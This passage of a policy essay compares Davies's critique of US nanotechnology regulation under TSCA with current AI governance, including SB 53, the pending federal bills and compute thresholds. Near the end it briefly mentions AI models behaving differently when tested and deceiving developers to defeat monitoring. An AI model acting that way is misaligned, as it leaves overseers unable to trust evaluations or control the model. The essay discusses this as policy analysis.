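The amendments dealt with some of Davies's complaints and left others alone:

| Problem in 2006 | Position after the 2016 amendments |
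|---|---|
| EPA needed some sign of risk, or high volume and exposure, to restrict an untested new chemical under section 5(e) | Insufficient information is enough by itself |
| A company could start production if EPA did not act in time | The company must wait for EPA's decision |
| EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" way to control an existing chemical | Congress removed the requirement |
| Courts reviewed major rules for "substantial evidence" | The standard remains |
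| New chemicals made in small amounts could get a lighter review | The exemption remains, with its limit in kilograms |
| "Particular molecular identity" defined a chemical | The definition remains |

For new chemicals, Congress removed the automatic go-ahead after a deadline and weakened the government's burden of proof, the two features Davies most wanted to keep out of his proposed law. EPA must now decide whether a new chemical is likely to present an unreasonable risk, and if it has too little information to judge, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical. EPA can also order tests without writing a full rule. A maker of a new kind of nanotube therefore faces a review fairly close to the premarket review Davies wanted, including the delay he worried about, since EPA often takes longer than 90 days.

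The low-volume exemption matters less than Davies feared. Bergeson and Hutton (2025) reported in *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on U.S. Developments on the Safety* that EPA reviewed three applications for nanomaterials in the year to mid-2024, denying two and leaving the third pending. JD Supra noted that in an earlier round the agency had allowed exemptions for a modified graphene and a modified titanium dioxide, but only with limits on exposure. The 10,000-kilogram threshold is still a poor measure for nanomaterials, but EPA has compensated by refusing exemptions or attaching conditions to them.

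For chemicals already on the market, the burden of proof is still on EPA. The best test of the amended section 6 is asbestos, on which the old version had failed. In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States, but gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to stop using it. The amendments had removed the "least burdensome" test, yet the rule still took almost eight years after they passed, even though asbestos is one of the best-studied hazards in industry.

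Opponents challenged the asbestos ban, and the case went to the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the 1989 rule under the same "substantial evidence" standard that applies to the new one. EPA told the court in June 2025 that it would reconsider the ban, then dropped that plan in July. EPA has never used section 6 to restrict a nanomaterial, and the asbestos case gives little reason to think it could do so quickly.

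Congress adopted one of Davies's 2008 draft amendments, the deletion of the "least burdensome" test, but not his changes to court review or to the definition of a new chemical. It amended the existing law and never seriously considered a separate one. This suggests that Davies was wrong in 2006 to think a new law would be easier to pass, and right to change his mind two years later.

Bosso's conclusion that fundamental reform was unlikely without a crisis does not fit these events well. He had reviewed nearly 90 papers on nanotechnology and governance published from 2003 to 2013, and found that around 2006 to 2009 many writers, including Davies, described the defects of TSCA and called for reform. After 2010 they turned to voluntary measures such as codes of conduct and certification, partly, he thought, because they had given up on Congress. Bosso explained the stalemate by path dependence,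 meaning that court rulings, agency routines and the settled positions of interest groups make an old law hard to replace.

Congress then passed the TSCA amendments in 2016 without a crisis, just as Bosso's paper was appearing. Bosso called them relatively modest, which is fair for existing chemicals but understates the change for new ones. European law and pressure from the states better explain why Congress acted. Davies had thought state rules might prompt it to do so, and the 2016 compromise did restrict the states' power to make their own.

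### Cosmetics

Congress did not act on cosmetics until December 2022, when it passed the Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act, which addresses nearly all of Davies's specific complaints. Manufacturers must register their facilities with the FDA, list their products and ingredients, and report serious injuries within 15 business days. Companies must also keep records that support the safety of their products, and the FDA can order a recall. Small businesses are exempt from some of these requirements.

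The Act does not require the FDA to approve a cosmetic before sale, and it has no special rules for nanomaterials. A company can still put a new nanoparticle in a face cream without first showing the government its safety data. Davies's 2006 outline would have required that kind of review.

### The European alternative

The European Union wrote nanomaterials into its existing laws, an option that Davies had considered and Congress did not take. Its 2009 cosmetics regulation requires the word "nano" next to such ingredients on the label. For many of them, companies must also notify the European Commission six months before sale. Since January 2020 its main chemicals law, REACH, has required companies to provide specific information on the nanoscale forms of the substances they register. A European company has to describe nanoscale zinc oxide separately, while an American company can treat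 it as ordinary zinc oxide for the purposes of the Inventory.

The results have been disappointing so far. According to the OECD, German authorities reviewed the REACH rules after five years and found that there was still too little data on which nanomaterials were on the market and how companies used them. Some of the necessary tests did not exist or did not yet work for nanomaterials. Companies did not have to update their files and often did not, and the European Chemicals Agency had checked only a few of the files. Registrants also found the rules for grouping similar nanoscale forms too complex to apply with confidence.

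Another gap resembles the supply-chain problem that Davies had raised with nanotubes and textiles. A company that buys an ordinary substance and turns it into a nanoscale form does not have to register the new form, so regulators may never hear of it. European laws also define nanomaterials in different ways, and the European Parliament rejected an attempt to bring the definition for food into line with the others.

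The European experience supports Davies's view that a law can cover nanomaterials explicitly. European law also gives regulators a legal basis for demanding data that EPA lacks for existing chemicals. But the experience also supports his critics, who said a law could do little until scientists agreed on tests. A separate American statute would have faced the same difficulty, probably with fewer staff to deal with it.

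### Harm and public reaction

Davies had warned that an accident could destroy public confidence in nanotechnology, but no such collapse has occurred. In March 2010 AOL News ran a series claiming that nanoparticles could cause disease and death and that the government was doing little about it. According to Bosso, the series alarmed the technology's promoters but got little public notice. The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office replied that the risks identified so far were "essentially theoretical" and that annual federal spending on health and safety research had grown from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010. The 2010 figure was close to the $100 million that industry and environmental groups had asked for in 2005, but only about 5 percent of the nanotechnology budget.

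Evidence that some nanomaterials are dangerous has become stronger. In October 2024 the European Union classified certain multi-walled carbon nanotubes as presumed human carcinogens, and as harmful to organs after repeated exposure. The classification covers tubes at least 30 nanometres wide and 5 micrometres long, dimensions that the EPA does not use to distinguish substances on the TSCA Inventory. The "presumed" category is usually based on animal studies and describes a material's potential to cause cancer, not how many people it has harmed. But the classification shows that the early worry that nanotubes might cause harm like asbestos does was reasonable for some of them.

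The amount of exposure is less clear. In a study commissioned by a manufacturer of single-walled nanotubes, researchers in Austria shredded lithium-ion batteries containing the tubes and found that shredding released nanofibres. Workplace concentrations stayed below the limit of one microgram per cubic metre recommended by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. However, the tests were on a laboratory scale, and the OECD notes that measurements in real recycling plants are still needed. Davies had worried about this kind of downstream exposure.

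Davies expected a rush of nanotechnology products and thought existing laws could not protect people from them. No visible crisis has occurred under those laws so far, which is evidence that the problem was less urgent than he thought. EPA's restrictions on new nanomaterials may be part of the reason, and if so, that supports his critics. The lack of a crisis is much weaker evidence that the products are safe. Harm can take decades to appear, as with asbestos, and nobody can link an illness to a nanomaterial if neither the patient nor the doctor knows about the exposure.

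Bosso doubted that nanotechnology would remain a subject of regulation. Once a product reaches the market, he argued, people care about its function, so an antimicrobial nanoparticle is regulated as a pesticide and one that carries medicine to the brain as a drug. This is a good argument against the single nanotechnology law that Davies proposed in 2006, but it does not apply to a nanotube in a tennis racket, which is neither a pesticide nor a drug and comes under the general law for chemicals. Davies had given up on a separate law by 2008.

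## How the argument carries over to AI

Writers on AI have made the same kind of argument as Davies far more often than they have drawn on his report. The idea that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it is now called the pacing problem. A small group of people, including some of Davies's colleagues, brought it from nanotechnology to AI, but two of the main works in that transition, from 2009 and 2011, do not cite him.

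### From nanotechnology to AI

David Rejeski directed the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies when it published Davies's report. In 2004 he had written that anyone who thought an existing regulatory framework could keep up with the current rate of change should "think again". In 2009, Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott quoted him in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* and described the pacing problem as "particularly acute" for nanotechnology. They thought the gap between technology and regulation was growing because technology was accelerating while gridlock slowed Congress and the threat of defeat in court slowed the agencies.

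Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, went on to edit a 2011 book about the pacing problem with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Rejeski, in *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier*, a chapter of that book, described three successive lags. Nanotechnology took 10 to 12 years to get from invention to market. Knowledge of the risks came later, because assessing just 190 nanomaterials already in production would have cost between $249 million and almost $1.2 billion, and the more thorough programme would have taken at least 34 years. Regulation came later still. An industrial hygienist warned in 1992 about inhaling very thin man-made fibres, and Rejeski counted more than 15 years before EPA said it would enforce reviews of carbon nanotubes. (It had in fact cleared one in 2005.)

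Rejeski's own figures suggest that accelerating innovation was not the main cause of the lag. The number of consumer products using nanotechnology rose at an almost constant rate, from around 50 in 2005 to 1,300 at the end of 2010, but testing and regulation were slow. Rejeski concluded that governments should treat pacing as a problem of learning and not simply try to act faster. He proposed an early warning officer in each agency and a confidential system for reporting safety problems, like the one American pilots use.

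Andrew Maynard, the project's former science adviser, helped bring this experience to AI. In 2023 he and Sean Dudley published an article in *Nature Nanotechnology* on applying lessons from nanotechnology to other advanced technologies, and he also wrote a magazine piece on what the excitement over nanotechnology could teach us about AI. Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues cited both in *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (2024). They took from the magazine piece the point that nanotechnology had benefited from involving people outside the field, which is quite different from Davies's analysis of statutes.

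The 2024 article compared biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, and found the pacing problem "at its extreme with AI", where advances came almost weekly and Congress had passed no binding requirements. Yet it concluded from biotechnology that old statutes and agencies can often cope with a new technology, while building a new regulatory system is slow and controversial. Marchant and his co-authors would fill the gaps with "soft law", such as voluntary programmes, private standards and self-regulation. Nanotechnology gives only weak support for soft law, since the article reports that many voluntary initiatives gained little traction, and EPA's stewardship programme missed most of the market.

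### Legal authority

Davies sorted the failures he found into gaps in authority, inadequate resources and poor fit, and these categories also suit US law on AI. The argument that existing authority is enough for AI resembles the one EPA's defenders made in 2006. In April 2023 the Federal Trade Commission and three other federal agencies jointly declared that their existing powers covered automated systems. Laws against discrimination and fraud still apply when a lender discriminates by algorithm or someone commits fraud with a chatbot.

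In 2009 Marchant and colleagues argued for preferring general laws on the principle that regulators should not treat a product more harshly because of the process used to make it. In 2006, for example, dozens of people in Germany complained of breathing problems after using a bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano, and some activists demanded a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. Public concern faded once the German government announced that the cleaner contained no nanotechnology, although the people affected were no better off.

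This reasoning works well for harms that the law already forbids, but it does not address Davies's main complaint that the government could not get safety information before people were exposed. Laws on fraud and discrimination mostly apply after someone has misused an AI system. They do not require a developer to test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, or to report the result.

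California addressed part of this gap in September 2025 with *SB 53*, which requires developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But the state does not approve the framework and cannot stop a release, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 53 is therefore closer to the looser plan Davies described in 2007, which needed no government approval, than to his original sustainability plan.

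The federal government at first actively opposed attempts by the states to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the mood changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented cyber capabilities. In a letter to the Senate that September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. The groups argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow.

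By early December 2026 three serious bills were before Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the 2016 TSCA amendments restricted the states.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main controls |
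|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, power to block release, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

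The MONITOR Act comes closest to the premarket review that Davies wanted. Under that kind of review, a developer would have to wait if nobody knew whether its model was safe. A power to block a model takes effect only if an official decides to use it, and the official may then have to defend the decision. Hashim and colleagues described MONITOR as in effect formalising what the Trump administration was already doing, so the statute lags behind government practice as well as technology.

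The SAFE AI Act draft would go further than Davies's proposal by having the government test models before a company uses them internally. Davies's law would have applied when a manufacturer wanted to sell a product, which made sense for products such as face cream. But a company can use an unreleased AI model for its own research for months, and according to the ARI letter, developers had not been fully open about losing control of such models.

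### Resources

A law that requires approval needs reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed federal framework that would rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The institute wrote that a requirement to pass review before release would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

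EPA faced hundreds of nanotechnology products from many firms, a workload that worried Davies. The institute counted roughly five frontier AI laboratories, so a regulator could plausibly examine every major model, although each would take far more work than a nanotechnology product such as a tennis racket. With so few developers, the institute thought government testing might be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors from scratch. The SAFE draft relies on government testing, while the other two bills rely on outside organisations.

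Liability could partly make up for the missing inspectors, since injured people and their lawyers would do some of the enforcement. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The institute considered liability the part of a framework that gives the other duties consequences, but also the hardest part to turn into a workable standard. Liability would do less for the victims of a catastrophe, because the harm could easily exceed what the company can pay.

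### Kilograms and operations

The closest parallel to Davies's work concerns thresholds, although neither he nor Anthropic has drawn it. TSCA's low-volume exemption has a limit in kilograms, and SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, usually called training compute. This total includes the original training run and later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks.

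Chemical weight and training compute both let officials set a threshold before they know how dangerous a chemical or model is. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, and to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does fairly well on these criteria, as weight did for chemicals. But although both quantities are easy to measure, they may not track the risk.

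In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 operations in training. Many had used considerably less. A user of the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), drew attention to this the next day in *backslashN's Shortform*. An Anthropic researcher confirmed that the figure included reinforcement learning, and another forum user pointed out that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

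Some of the most capable models in the world therefore appear to fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, just over 14 months after the governor signed the bill. The legislature wrote that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, but it did not mention that frontier models might need less compute than the definition requires.

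A model below the compute threshold is exempt from more than a chemical was under the low-volume exemption. The chemical company still had to apply to EPA, whereas SB 53 requires no transparency report for the smaller model and only encourages its developer to report safety incidents. The whistleblower provisions are better drafted. They protect certain safety staff at any company that has trained a frontier model, and they cover catastrophic risks from all the company's foundation models, a broader category with no compute threshold. If Anthropic has trained one model above the threshold, those employees are also protected when they report catastrophic risks from its other models.

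There is also an important difference between the two thresholds. The surface area of a kilogram of particles depends on their size and density, and that relationship never changes. If surface area had proved to be the right measure of risk, EPA could have adjusted the limit for particle size once and left it alone. The relationship between compute and capability keeps moving as developers find better training methods. Suppose that a certain capability takes C operations today, that the legal threshold is T, and that better methods divide the requirement by g each year. The capability falls to the threshold after

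t = log(C/T) / log(g) years.

If a capability takes 4 × 10^26 operations now and the requirement halves every year, the requirement will fall to the SB 53 threshold of 10^26 in two years. If it falls to a quarter every year, that will take one year. These rates are only illustrations, but any fixed threshold will go out of date as long as methods keep improving.

An earlier version of California's bill would have made the number easier to change by letting the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators replaced that power with the annual report, which only makes recommendations. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would then have to pass an amendment to change the number. Davies's outline would have left such changes to EPA.

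Replacing compute with another measure would not be simple. Kaplan discussed a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss would reflect improvements in method that a count of operations misses, but it would not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. SB 53's count includes that stage.

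### Limits of the analogy

TSCA fitted carbon nanotubes badly, but it plainly applied to them because they were chemicals, so Davies could read the act clause by clause to find where it failed. General-purpose AI has no equivalent statute. The laws that apply to it cover particular uses, such as lending or medicine, so a review like his would find few defective clauses about models themselves. The problem is mostly a lack of law, which strengthens the case for a new statute but gives its drafters less experience to draw on.

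AI models are also harder to test than nanomaterials. A toxicologist can expose rats to nanotubes and measure the damage to their lungs, and a manufacturer can list the main ways in which people will come into contact with its product. The tests for nanomaterials were poor in 2006, but toxicologists knew roughly what to measure. People can use a general AI model for almost anything, so no list of uses is complete. To deal with this, SB 53 names a few catastrophic outcomes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It also lets each large developer choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, whereas Davies would have left the tests to EPA.

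Davies's burden of proof assumed that honest tests would give reliable evidence, and a chemical behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. A developer might run every required test on an AI model in good faith and still get a misleading result, because the model might behave differently when tested. SB 53 treats a model's deception of its developer to defeat monitoring as a reportable incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

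Other parts of the analogy are stronger. SB 53 has a weakness like the supply-chain gap that Davies found in TSCA. On its plain wording, the law treats a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold, so it does not cover a small firm that modifies someone else's large model with little computing power.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. In response to critics, who often object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology and AI a general-purpose one, Hatz argued that a precedent can still supply concepts, serve as a warning against approaches that will not work and make ambitious proposals thinkable. Davies's three types of failure are useful in this way because they help to locate a problem whatever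 the technology. His product-by-product approval process is harder to apply to AI because it depends on knowing what the product is for.

### Is speed the problem?

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, has argued that the complaint that law lags behind technology needs breaking down into specific legal problems. As Marchant and colleagues summarised her 2007 paper, there are four:

- The law may lack suitable restrictions on a new risk.
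- People may not know how existing law applies.
- Existing rules may cover too much or too little.
- Technology may make a rule obsolete.

The remedies differ from problem to problem. There is no federal duty to test an AI model before release, and creating one would take a new statute. A court decision or a liability clause could settle who is liable when an AI agent damages a stranger's property. A compute threshold that covers too little needs a new number or a different measure. In Davies's case, EPA used a 2008 policy paper to settle whether nanotubes were new chemicals, without any change in the law. Bennett Moses also co-wrote the 2024 comparison, which cited her for the view that special laws for one technology are risky and broader existing ones usually preferable.

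Rejeski's 2004 remark suggests that technology moves too fast for piecemeal repair, because the next clause fails while legislators are still fixing the last one. Recent events give this some support. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment, longer than it took for frontier models to slip below California's threshold. Congress can move faster when it wants to. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a LessWrong post, noted that the core of one AI proposal went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. But introducing a bill is easier than passing one, and TSCA reform took seven years from the first serious attempt.

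The reply is convincing for rules that contain fixed numbers or technical definitions, but much less so for general powers. Since 2016, EPA has had to restrict a new chemical if the agency lacks the information to judge its risk, and that duty applies even to materials invented after Congress wrote it. A similar duty for AI models would still apply after training methods improved, although someone would have to decide which models it covered. Marchant and colleagues suggested in 2009 that laws on nanotechnology include an expiry date or compulsory periodic reviews. SB 53 has such a review, but the law will still fall behind the technology if the legislature does not act on it.

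The SAFE draft would address the pacing problem by letting regulators slow the technology, which Davies never proposed for nanotechnology as a whole. CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on the growth of their models' capabilities, or on the inputs to development, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth would give regulators time to catch up, but they would first need a reliable way to measure that growth.
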